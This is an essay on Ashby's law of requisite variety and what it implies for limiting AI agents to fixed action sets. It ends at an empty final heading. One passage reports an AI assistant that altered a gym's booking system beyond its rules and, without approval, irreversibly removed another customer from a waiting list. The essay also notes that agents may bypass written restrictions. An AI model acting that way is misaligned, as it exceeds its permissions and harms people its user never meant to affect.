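# Requisite variety and the limits of restricting AI systems to a fixed set of actions

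## What does it mean to regulate with a fixed set of actions?

The law of requisite variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a controller with few responses can reduce the variation in what it controls by only a limited amount. The law matters for AI safety because developers often restrict an AI system to a short, fixed list of actions. A system that can do little seems unlikely to do much harm, but it may also lack the right response when its surroundings change. Ashby's law looks like a proof that it eventually will.

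Ashby (1903–1972) came to the subject from medicine. According to his *Autobiography*, he worked as a clinical psychiatrist for London County Council from 1930, directed research at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester from 1947 to 1959, and was a professor at the University of Illinois from 1961 to 1970. The law grew out of notebooks that he kept for 44 years; the University of Illinois Archives counts 25 notebooks. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (2001), trace the field's name to the Greek for "steersman", which the mathematician Norbert Wiener revived in 1948. Wiener, Ashby and their colleagues wanted one set of concepts for regulation, whether in a brain, a gun-aiming mechanism or an economy. Ashby was less interested in what a machine was made of, or what it would do next, than in the whole set of things it could do. His motive was clinical;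 he wrote in the preface that the point of the book was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick patient "of fearful complexity".

### The parts of a regulation problem

Suppose the occupants of a room with a thermostat want the temperature to stay between 19 and 22 degrees Celsius. The temperature is the outcome, and that range is the acceptable set. Cold nights and open windows are disturbances, which are conditions that the thermostat does not choose and that would push the temperature out of the range. The thermostat is the regulator, meaning whatever chooses actions to keep outcomes acceptable. Engineers more often call this a "controller".

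In Heylighen and Joslyn's version of the example, the thermostat can either heat or do nothing. These two options are its action set, the fixed list of actions that a regulator may take at one step. It also needs a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the regulator observes. The thermostat's policy is to heat if the room is colder than the set temperature and otherwise do nothing.

Ashby laid out problems of this kind in a table, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each action. An outcome table for the thermostat might look like this:

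| Condition outside | Heat | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night | In range | Too cold |
| Mild day | Too warm | In range |
| Heat wave | Far too warm | Too warm |

The mild day gets a row because the thermostat has to respond to it, even though it disturbs nothing unless the heater is running. A policy picks one cell from each row. The rows for the cold night and the mild day each contain a good cell, but the row for the heat wave has none, and a better sensor or a cleverer rule can't add one. Fixing this requires adding a column, by buying a cooling unit, or changing what the row contains.

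The entries come from the physics of the house and the weather. Ashby called this part of the problem "the hard external world", which the regulator has to take for granted. A builder can still alter it with thicker walls, which weaken the effect of a cold night before the thermostat does anything. Heylighen and Joslyn call this passive absorption "buffering". But however good the insulation, a wall alone cannot keep a room warmer than the average temperature outdoors.

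Ashby's other examples have the same parts. For an automatic pilot, the outcome is the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll, the acceptable set is a band of small angles, and the disturbances include gusts and passengers moving about the cabin. For a cyclist, the outcome is mainly the angle of lean. In each case, Ashby judged the regulator by how little of the disturbance reaches the outcome. An air conditioner is poor, for example, if someone in the room with the blinds drawn can feel the day getting hotter.

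### Counting possibilities

Ashby defined variety as the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set. The string c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but only three different ones, so its variety is three.

Variety depends on which differences are distinguishable. Ashby's example was a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. The arms can form 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36. For regulation, the differences that count are those that call for a different action. Rain and sleet are different weather to a meteorologist, but on two equally cold nights they require much the same response from a thermostat. So even if the world is endlessly varied, that alone does not determine how many actions a regulator needs.

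Variety is often easier to work with as a base-2 logarithm, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits, and the thermostat's two actions have a variety of 1 bit. Bits are convenient because they can be added when independent possibilities combine, whereas counts have to be multiplied. Ashby gave the example of a farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, and his wife, who can tell their sex but not their breed. The farmer distinguishes 3 bits and his wife 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or 2⁴ = 16 kinds of chick.

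A plain count treats every possibility alike, however rare. Entropy, a measure that Ashby took from the information theorist Claude Shannon, weights them by probability. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Ashby calculated the entropy of a British traffic light, which shows red for 25 seconds, red and yellow together for 5, green for 25 and yellow for 5. A motorist who arrives at a random moment sees these signals with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08, which gives an entropy of 1.63 bits. Four equally likely signals would give 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities and the same as the plain count (log₂ 4).

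The two measures can give the same disturbance different weight. A heat wave that comes once in twenty years adds almost nothing to the entropy of the weather, but it takes up a full row of the outcome table, and if it kills someone, its rarity doesn't make that outcome much more acceptable. Ashby urged caution in using Shannon's measure outside telephone engineering. Among other things, the measure requires a complete list of possibilities with probabilities that add up to one, which someone designing a regulator for open surroundings seldom has.

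### Few actions, poor information, poor choice

People call a system "restricted" when it lacks a useful action, but also when it has inaccurate information or responds to accurate information with the wrong action. These problems are easy to confuse because their symptoms look alike, but adding another action helps only with the first. Suppose a room with a thermostat is uncomfortable. The thermostat may control a heater but no cooler, so it can do nothing useful in July. Or it may have all the equipment it needs, but its sensor is on a sunny wall and reads 24 degrees while the occupants shiver. Or the sensor may be accurate and the equipment complete, but an electrician has crossed two wires, so the heater comes on when the room is warm.

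Ashby distinguished a shortage of actions from a shortage of information, under the heading "sensory and motor restriction". His examples of lost information include a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and a railway signalman in fog, who knows that there is fog but not where his trains are. His examples of lost actions include a missing arm and a stuck ship's rudder. In his scheme, both kinds of loss restrict a single channel that runs from the disturbance through the regulator to the world, and a restriction anywhere along it makes full regulation impossible.

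The crossed wires are a separate trouble. Heylighen and Joslyn cover it with what they call the law of requisite knowledge: besides having a suitable action, a regulator must "know" which one suits the disturbance at hand. The knowledge can be as humble as the way a designer has joined up the parts. Without it the regulator can only try actions blindly, and the longer the list of actions, the smaller the chance of hitting on the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* puts a number on this, namely the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's action once the disturbance is known. It is zero when the disturbance fully settles the action. At the other extreme, complete ignorance, it equals the whole entropy of the actions. (The good regulator theorem of 1970, on which a good controller must be a model of what it controls, is a close relative.)

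A longer list of actions can help or hurt a regulator that chooses badly. When an AI system with a short list of tools fails at a task, the cause may be the list, the information the system had, or the way it chose, and the failure alone does not show which. Ashby's law is usually quoted about the list. "Restricted," without further qualification, describes a system with few actions.

### How developers restrict AI systems

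Many current AI systems are agents. An agent is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, together with tools, data and memory that let it act as well as write. One way to restrict an agent is to give it an approved list of tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies advise organisations to hold agents to a regularly checked "allow list" of tools and versions. They also recommend starting with a limited "action space" and widening it in phases. They would forbid agents to modify their own privileges; if agents could do so, a fixed list would not stay fixed for long.

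The agencies recommend several other limits alongside the allow list, and not all of them fix the action set. A deny list rules out particular actions and leaves everything else open, including actions its author didn't think of. If a written "do-not-do" rule is only an instruction to the model, it changes the policy but leaves the forbidden action available. The agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of an objective. A block in the software that carries out the agent's commands removes the action, whatever the model produces. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which narrows the range of situations the agent will meet without changing its list of actions.

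The number of tools an agent has is not a good guide to the variety of its actions. An agent with one tool that can run any command on a computer has a far larger action set than an agent with fifty tools that each perform one fixed action.

A menu of set replies is a much tighter restriction. A customer-service program that picks from eight prewritten answers has an action set of eight, or 3 bits, no matter what customers write. An answer-only system is harder to classify, because it can only write text for a person to read, and cannot send payments or delete files, but it composes that text itself. In one of his exercises, Ashby supposed that English carries 10 bits per word, and at that rate a hundred-word answer has a variety of 1,000 bits. The restriction prevents the system from affecting the world directly and leaves any action to the reader. The agencies draw a similar line between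 generative AI, which makes text and images for people to use or act on, and agentic AI, which can act without human intervention.

In driverless vehicles, the restriction to a fixed set of actions may apply only some of the time. Such a vehicle can steer and brake by fine degrees in ordinary driving, but its designers may give it only a few fallback manoeuvres for when something goes wrong, such as slowing down, pulling over or stopping in the lane. It then has the fewest options in the most unusual conditions. The cyber agencies similarly recommend that software agents stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. Designers who rely on this treat stopping as a safe default action, meaning one that is acceptable in every situation the system can meet, though whether it is depends on the job.

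The agencies illustrate the reason for limits like these with a scenario in which a company gives a software-update agent permission to write anywhere in its file system. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A real case followed within months. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an August news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and which it could not undo.

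An assistant with no command for changing other people's bookings could not have removed that customer, but it also could not have helped a receptionist correct a mistake on the same waiting list. Must a system with a fixed set of actions fail at its task once the situations it meets are varied enough? Does taking actions away make it safer?

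## What does Ashby's law prove, and on what conditions?

Ashby's proof is in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby asked his readers to forget about regulation for a while and picture a game. Two players, D and R, have a table in front of them. D moves first and chooses a row. R sees which row it is and chooses a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome. R wins if the letter is a. The first table in the chapter is a kind one:

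| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c.

D stands for the disturbances and R for the regulator, so this is an outcome table like the thermostat's. The rules favour R by always letting it see the disturbance before acting and take as long as necessary to find the best column. Any limit on R therefore also applies to a regulator with a dirty sensor or a bad policy.

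### Counting rows and columns

Some tables make the game too easy to be interesting. If a column contains the same outcome twice, R can give one answer to two different moves, and to that extent does not need to pay attention. Ashby therefore set such tables aside and kept those in which no column repeats an outcome. His example has nine rows and three columns. With γ moved to the front, so that the three k's fall on a diagonal, it looks like this:

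| D's move | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

Suppose R ignores the target and only tries to end up with as few different letters as possible over all nine rows. R might choose k in row 1 (column γ), row 2 (column α) and row 3 (column β). No column contains a second k, so row 4 has to bring in a new letter. No column repeats any other letter either, so with three columns, R can use each letter in at most three rows. Nine rows therefore need at least 9/3 = 3 letters.

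The general proof is just as short. Let the table have r rows and c columns, and let R's policy lead to m different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so it can serve at most c rows. Together the m outcomes serve at most m × c rows, and they have to serve all r of them. Hence m × c ≥ r, or

m ≥ r/c.

If r/c is not a whole number, m is at least r/c rounded up. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) derives the law from the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two pigeons.

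R cannot always reduce the number of different outcomes to r/c. In the table above, rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 have no letter in common, so they need five different letters. Five are also enough for the whole table: k for rows 1 to 3, b for row 4, c for row 5, h for rows 6 and 9, and j for rows 7 and 8. The bound of three depends only on the table's size and the absence of repeats, while the true minimum also depends on where the letters are.

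Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, which gives the law its usual form:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions).

For the nine-row table, that is about 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits, or three outcomes again. Doubling the number of actions lowers the floor by one bit. A regulator that always makes the same move has zero bits of variety, so D alone determines the outcome.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the variety of outcomes, but writers have sometimes mistaken it for something stronger. Ashby himself wrote loosely that the difference on the right *is* the minimum. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, turned that into an equation, by which R could hold the outcomes to three in a table where the best possible is five. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, reversed the inequality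 sign, so that the outcomes have *at most* this much variety. He then concluded that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. That is wrong because a regulator can have a thousand actions and still have none that help.

### The same bound in entropy

Ashby gave a second proof for disturbances that arrive in an endless stream, some more often than others. It uses entropy instead of a plain count. D and R now stand for the disturbance and the action, and E stands for the outcome, after "essential variables", Ashby's name for the quantities an organism has to keep within limits. The conditional entropy H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the disturbance is known. H(R,D) is the uncertainty about the two together.

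The proof needs a counterpart to the rule against repeats. In a table without repeats, anyone who knows the column and the outcome can work out the row. So once the action is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

The rest takes four steps.

1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). Both sides equal H(R,D), because the uncertainty about a pair is the uncertainty about one member plus whatever then remains about the other.
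2. H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). This replaces H(D|R) with H(E|R), which by assumption is at least as large.
3. H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E). A pair is never more uncertain than its two members taken separately.
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges to H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D).

The last term, H(R|D), measures missing knowledge in the law of requisite knowledge. When this term is zero, the result has the same form as the counting version.

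Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, which gives them an entropy of 2 bits, and a regulator uses each of two actions half the time, which gives its actions 1 bit. If a fixed policy sets the action for each disturbance, the outcomes have at least 1 bit of entropy. If the regulator tosses a coin instead, H(R|D) is 1 bit and the minimum rises to 2 bits, the same as if it had only one action. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, note that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between action and disturbance, or how much one reveals about the other. Variety in the actions therefore lowers the minimum only to the extent that the actions depend on the disturbance.

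H(R) depends on how many actions the regulator has and how often it uses each. With c actions, H(R) is at most log₂ c bits, and it is lower if the regulator nearly always picks the same action.

Girolami and colleagues also warn that Shannon's entropy is meant for long runs of independent trials. For a single trial, or for trials that influence each other, they use Ashby's count of possibilities instead. That count is the safer guide for a designer whose regulator must cope with one severe heat wave.

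### When outcomes repeat

Many tables repeat outcomes within a column. One of Ashby's earlier examples has five rows and four columns, and its column γ reads a, a, a, a, b. If D never chooses row 5, R can win by playing γ every time, without seeing D's choice. Even the less helpful column α reads b, a, d, d, d, so if R always plays α, the five disturbances produce only three outcomes.

He extended the law to cover such cases. Suppose an outcome can appear up to k times in one column. It can then serve k rows per column and k × c rows in all, so there are at least r/(k × c) different outcomes. In bits,

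V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log₂ k − V(actions).

The entropy proof needs only a weaker assumption, H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, and K then comes off the floor at the end. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, K stands for buffering, such as a house gets from thicker walls. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) combines everything in an extended law that it credits to Aulin-Ahmavaara. With B for buffering and A for the action, this is

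H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B.

People often quote the law without the buffering term, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version as a general statement, but it is still in use. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes cybernetics as the missing theory of AI agents, states as a theorem that complete control requires V(regulator) ≥ V(environment). The paper derives a design rule from this theorem, that an agent's range of outputs and its range of internal states must each match the variety of its environment for the agent to complete tasks robustly. The theorem is false without a condition on repeats. If a single action gives the desired outcome in a thousand different situations, a regulator with zero bits of variety has complete control.

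Another way to handle repeats is to keep the formula but count disturbances differently. Ryan counts two disturbances as one if the same response counters both, and notes in a footnote that the law depends heavily on this way of counting. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam likewise define the environment as the set of states that require different behaviour from the system.

Disturbances don't always merge into separate kinds, as one of Ashby's exercises shows. A butler knows that one guest is coming to dinner but not who it is. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. Mr. C has a drink in common with each of the others, but Mr. A and Mrs. B have none in common. There seem to be two kinds of guest, with Mr. C belonging to both. It is safer to count the members of a group in which no two disturbances share an acceptable action, because a regulator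 needs at least that many actions. Mr. A and Mrs. B form such a group, so the butler needs at least two drinks. He has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar, so he can serve gin to Mrs. B and sherry to either man.

### How many actions success takes

The bounds so far limit only how many different outcomes there are, and having few outcomes doesn't make them good. A room that is always at 5 degrees has an outcome variety of zero, but it is too cold for its occupants. If they are equally happy at 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees, the regulator doesn't need to hold the temperature to a single value.

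A bound on success follows from the same kind of counting. Let g be the number of outcomes in the acceptable set, and let k be the largest number of times that any one of *them* appears in a column. A column then has at most k × g acceptable cells. To succeed against every disturbance, the policy has to pick an acceptable cell in each of the r rows, and c columns can provide for at most c × k × g rows. So c × k × g ≥ r, and the regulator needs

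c ≥ r/(k × g)

actions.

Suppose there are 600 disturbances. If only one outcome is acceptable and no column repeats it, the regulator needs at least 600 actions. If ten outcomes are acceptable, again without repeats, it needs at least 60. If each of the ten can appear up to twelve times in a column, the minimum is 600/(12 × 10) = 5. A regulator with three actions could then handle at most 360 disturbances and would fail on at least 240.

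The formula also applies to the thermostat. Its table has three outside conditions and one acceptable outcome, "in range", which appears once in each column. The thermostat therefore needs at least three actions. It has only two, so it must fail in at least one condition, which in the table is the heat wave.

A cooling unit would give the thermostat three actions. The owner could instead build heavier walls, which would hold enough of the day's warmth to carry the room through a cold night without heating. "Do nothing" would then work in two of the three conditions, so k would be 2 and the minimum would fall to 3/2, or two actions in practice. The thermostat already has two actions, but they are "heat" and "do nothing", so it would still fail in the heat wave. "Cool" and "do nothing" would work, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two pairs because it only counts actions.

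The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. A regulator with fewer than r/(k × g) actions is certain to fail against some disturbance. A regulator with enough actions may still fail, because every row must also contain an acceptable cell, and the regulator must identify the current row and choose the right column.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also note that a system that can respond differently to every condition may still respond inappropriately. They add further necessary conditions, one for each scale at which an observer might describe the system. For example, an army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings, yet it cannot move a large object unless the ants coordinate. A single total for variety would miss this shortage of large-scale actions. The added conditions can identify more systems that are bound to fail, but meeting all of them does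 not prove that a system will work.

### Regulation as the correction of errors

The law is closely related to Shannon's Theorem 10, a result in communication theory. Suppose a message arrives with errors in it, and a second line, the correction channel, carries the information the receiver needs to repair them. The amount needed is the uncertainty that remains about what was sent once the receiver has seen what arrived. If a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and flips one in a hundred at random, the receiver needs about 81 bits a second to correct about ten errors, because the corrections have to convey where the errors are.

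According to the theorem, quoted in full in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, suitable coding lets a correction channel remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the channel has at least this capacity.

Ashby matched the problem of regulation to the problem of correcting noise, part by part. The noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message has zero entropy because the regulator has to "transmit" a constant outcome. He concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991) repeats the claim. Cody and colleagues quote a version in which the limit is the regulator's capacity as "a channel for variety".

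One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the rudder to one of fifty positions every second, which amounts to (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough for full control, and Ashby asked the reader to estimate from it how much variety the gusts, traffic and shoals can have. The answer is at most 6.3 bits a second if the ship and the sea absorb none of that variety by themselves, and it may be more if they absorb some.

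Shannon's theorem matches Ashby's law only in part, although Krippendorff's restatement in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* describes it as an "isomorph" of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure. Under Shannon's theorem, correcting errors requires enough capacity, and enough capacity makes correction possible, because a receiver who learns that a digit is wrong can always change it. But a thermostat with a perfect weather forecast and no cooling unit can do nothing about the heat. For outcome tables in general, enough capacity is necessary for control but may not be sufficient.

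### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that the law is "a limited tautology" and not generally applicable. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss good options when designing controllers. Dewhurst did accept that the law offers one strategy among others.

Ashby had conceded much of this in 1956. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. He compared it with the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new circuit or material could overthrow it, and an experiment can only fill in the table. Ryan likewise calls it a mathematical theorem and not a physical law. A real case in which a few actions control many disturbances therefore doesn't refute the law, because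 its table has repeats or a large set of acceptable outcomes. Such cases do count against applying the simple formula without checking the table first.

Ashby admitted that his law was "trite in the simple cases". For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He thought the law became useful in systems too large for intuition, but he chose a poor example. He argued that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted under the law to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this, which means the claim goes beyond the theorem. It also assumes that no single order settled many situations at once, as a curfew does.

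The version of the law that counts only disturbances requiring different responses is the hardest to defend against the charge of tautology, because it comes close to the statement that a regulator needs as many responses as it needs. The bound r/(k × g) is less empty, because an engineer can estimate r, k and g before anyone has devised a policy, and can be wrong about each.

It also answers Dewhurst's worry about missed options. If a regulator has a tenth of the actions it needs, a designer can close the gap equally well by adding the other nine tenths, by raising k or g tenfold, or by keeping nine out of ten disturbances away from the regulator. A designer who knows only that it takes variety to counter variety will add actions.

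## When is a small set of actions enough?

In a single round, a regulator succeeds if its action set contains an acceptable response to the disturbance that occurs and its policy picks that response. An action set has coverage if it contains an acceptable response to every possible disturbance. Coverage depends on which actions are in the set, and their number matters only because a set that is too small cannot cover every disturbance.

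Ashby's butler has coverage with two drinks. Set against the three possible guests, his cellar looks like this:

| Guest | Whisky | Gin | Sherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | no | no | yes |
| Mrs. B | no | yes | no |
| Mr. C | no | no | yes |

Every row has a "yes", so he can please whoever comes. The whisky raises the variety of the cellar from two to three but is of no use to anyone. He has to see the guest before he pours. If he had to pour first, he would need one drink that all three accept, and no such drink exists, because Mr. A and Mrs. B have no drink in common.

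An available action only helps if the system will use it. A bartender whose employer forbids him to open the gin might as well not have any. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety. One of their examples is a heating system that is powerful enough for the room but whose settings never let it run at full power. Bad timing can also make an action useless, as in their example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.

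### The smallest set that works

A set of actions is enough if, for every disturbance, it contains at least one action that leads to an acceptable outcome. The size of the smallest such set is a more exact measure of the variety a regulator needs than the number of disturbances.

Suppose a shop that sells cordless drills wants a program to settle complaints. The shop gives refunds only in the first month, replaces a drill only while the model is in stock, and repairs only faults that develop after the first month. Six complaints come in:

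| Complaint | Refund | Replacement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived broken, model discontinued | yes | no | no |
| Arrived broken, model in stock | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong colour, right one in stock | yes | yes | no |
| Motor failed in month six, model in stock | no | yes | yes |
| Battery failed in month six, model in stock | no | yes | yes |
| Motor failed in month six, model discontinued | no | no | yes |

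The first and last complaints have no remedy in common, so the program needs at least two actions. Refund and repair together settle all six complaints, so two are enough. A designer who starts with replacement, because it settles four complaints and the others settle only three each, will end up needing all three actions.

Finding the smallest set of actions that handles every disturbance is a set-cover problem, which means choosing the fewest overlapping groups that together include everything. Here, each group is the set of disturbances that one action can handle. Set cover is NP-hard, and no known method finds the smallest set quickly for every large table. Checking a fixed action set is much easier because it only requires finding a "yes" in each disturbance's row, though in practice the hard part is listing the disturbances.

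The way a designer divides the disturbances can also make an action look more useful than it is. The rows for the failed motor and the failed battery in month six are identical as long as the model is in stock, and so are the second and third rows. Merging the identical rows leaves four complaints, and each remedy settles two of them, so replacement loses its apparent advantage, though refund and repair are still the best pair.

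### A long list with a gap

Now suppose the shop gives the program six actions, and the messages are of five kinds:

| Message | Refund | Replacement | Repair | Voucher | Tracking link | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived broken | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Motor failed in month six | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Parcel is a day late | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cannot find the switch | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
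| Battery is smoking | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The program's actions have more variety than the messages, about 2.6 bits against 2.3, but none of them is useful to the customer with the smoking battery. Adding a hundred more kinds of voucher would not change that. A program with only four actions would do better if it could send a replacement, a tracking link, a manual, and a warning to get away from the drill and call the fire brigade.

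Whether a set of actions is enough also depends on the target outcome, even when the regulator and the disturbances stay the same. In Ashby's table of five disturbances and four moves, two moves are enough for the regulator, R, to guarantee outcome a, and two are enough for outcome d. No move produces outcome b against disturbances 2 or 3, and outcome c appears nowhere in the table.

Wang and colleagues come close to this idea when they describe an AI agent's capability as "state-space coverage", but they measure it by comparing the number of states in the regulator with the number in the environment. The drill program passes this comparison but misses the one message that could lead to a house burning down. Chin and colleagues describe the requirement better in one passage, writing that a system's responses must adequately cover the inputs it receives from its environment. They add that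 designers often cannot know all those inputs in advance, especially in social settings, where norms and beliefs change.

### What to do when the actions are fixed

In chapter 13 of his book, Ashby considers a regulator that is too small for its surroundings and mentions three remedies. One is to enlarge the regulator, which a fixed action set rules out. The other two do not change the regulator.

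A small set of actions can be enough if the standard of success is lowered. In Ashby's table, no single move always gives outcome a, but move γ always gives either a or b. If b is also acceptable, a regulator with only that move succeeds every time without observing the disturbance. Ashby called lowering standards "a somewhat trivial solution", though one to keep in mind.

A milder version is to choose which failures to accept. An ecologist who cannot control every infection might concentrate on viruses and leave the bacteria, or prevent new outbreaks and let existing ones spread. It matters who makes this choice. Ashby assumed that something outside the regulator had already settled what was acceptable, for example that a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet. He counted a mouse as having survived a cat if it lost one ear, but not if it was in four pieces. The drill shop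 could decide that a complaint is "settled" once the customer has received any reply at all. One action would then be enough for every message, even though it would do nothing about the smoking battery.

The second remedy is to find a constraint, Ashby's term for any relation that makes the actual variety smaller than it could be. The three lamps of a British traffic light could show eight combinations if they were independent, but they show only four. A first estimate of the disturbances often counts combinations that never occur. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each either present or absent in any given second. If the dangers are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If no more than two ever occur at once, there are 56, and if no more than one does, there are 11, including the case with no danger.

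Ashby thought that a regulator that could not be enlarged or helped in some other way could succeed only if a constraint was discovered. He also thought the world was full of constraints. For example, an anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of an aeroplane only because it cannot jump from one part of the sky to another. He suggested the turbulent river below Niagara as an example of a place with few constraints.

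Some variety has no bearing on the goal. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), a study of how cities manage water, treats such variety as noise. One of its diagrams compares two institutions, one with a wider range of responses than the other. In simple enough conditions, both have more responses than they need. The diagram illustrates the theory and does not report measurements, but it is consistent with the tables above. Where a few actions already give coverage, adding more does not increase success.

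Assuming a constraint, unlike accepting a lower standard, means making a claim about the world that can be false. If an insect has 11 good responses to dangers that are assumed to arrive one at a time, it is in trouble the first time two arrive together, unless one of its responses suits both.

### Changing the surroundings

A designer can also make a constraint where none exists. Ashby counted a rabbit's burrow and a hermit crab's shell as part of the machinery that protects the animal, even though the animal did not grow them. He contrasted two extreme kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell makes all sorts of blows and bites negligible, so the tortoise need not tell them apart. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and have a parry for each attack.

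Engineers often reduce the number of disturbances a system has to respond to, as a shell does. A train driver has no steering wheel because the rails hold the train on its course. In an outcome table, rails change the entries so that a gust from the left and a gust from the right lead to the same acceptable outcome, whatever the driver does. A fence around an industrial robot instead removes a row. If nobody can come within reach of the arm, the robot does not need a good response to a person standing there, and can get by with a few repeated movements. An operator that keeps its driverless taxis to streets it has mapped in advance removes the rows for all other streets. Following the cyber agencies' advice to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks removes the rows for higher-risk tasks.

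This approach can fail when the surroundings no longer match what the designer set up. A train cannot steer round a fallen tree. People climb over fences, and unmapped roadworks appear. Each of these puts a disturbance back into the table, often one that the designer never considered when choosing the actions. Designers therefore usually add a response for when the barrier fails, such as a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. How well that response works depends on how good an action stopping is in that situation.

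### The popular form of the law

Many writers would still judge the drill program by comparing its number of actions with the number of situations it faces. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) takes Ashby's law to require that a controller have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. His example is a robot that installs four types of screw. If two new types are added, the robot must distinguish six situations and act accordingly. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, gives a similar version of the law, in which the variety of responses must match the variety of disturbances.

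On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn give a counterexample to this popular form of the law. A bacterium searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. Its surroundings present many kinds of danger and opportunity, yet these two actions are normally enough for it to reach a favourable place.

The same page derives the popular form from the assumption that the same reaction to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. This assumption, the condition against repeats, fails for Gershenson's robot if the two new types of screw differ from the old ones only in length and the robot turns every screw until it is tight. Four actions would then still be enough for six types of screw.

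Ashby's own extended law, which allows an outcome to appear up to k times in a column, has room for the bacterium. Suppose it can meet 1,000 situations and the only outcome that counts is reaching a favourable place. If no column repeats an outcome, two actions can succeed in at most two of the situations. If an action can lead to a favourable place from 500 of them, the lower limit on the variety of outcomes is

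log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 500 − log₂ 2 = 0 bits,

which permits success every time. The bacterium therefore contradicts the popular form but not the law that Ashby proved.

The bacterium has a weakness as a counterexample, because one random movement seldom takes it from a bad place to a good one. It succeeds because it can keep moving, so someone defending the popular form could reply that it makes a long series of choices and has far more than two responses over the whole search. Heylighen and Joslyn also claim only that the movements are "normally" sufficient, which is a lower standard than success against every disturbance. If a poison has spread evenly through the surroundings, the bacterium has no better place to find. The butler is a clearer counterexample, since he serves three guests with two drinks and pours only once.

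Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that, because the variety of possible disturbances is unlimited, we should always try to maximise a system's internal variety. This is hard to reconcile with their bacterium example. No finite list of actions can match unlimited disturbances one by one, and a longer list prepares a regulator better only if the additions fill gaps, so the butler would gain nothing from ten more kinds of whisky.

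### The right scale

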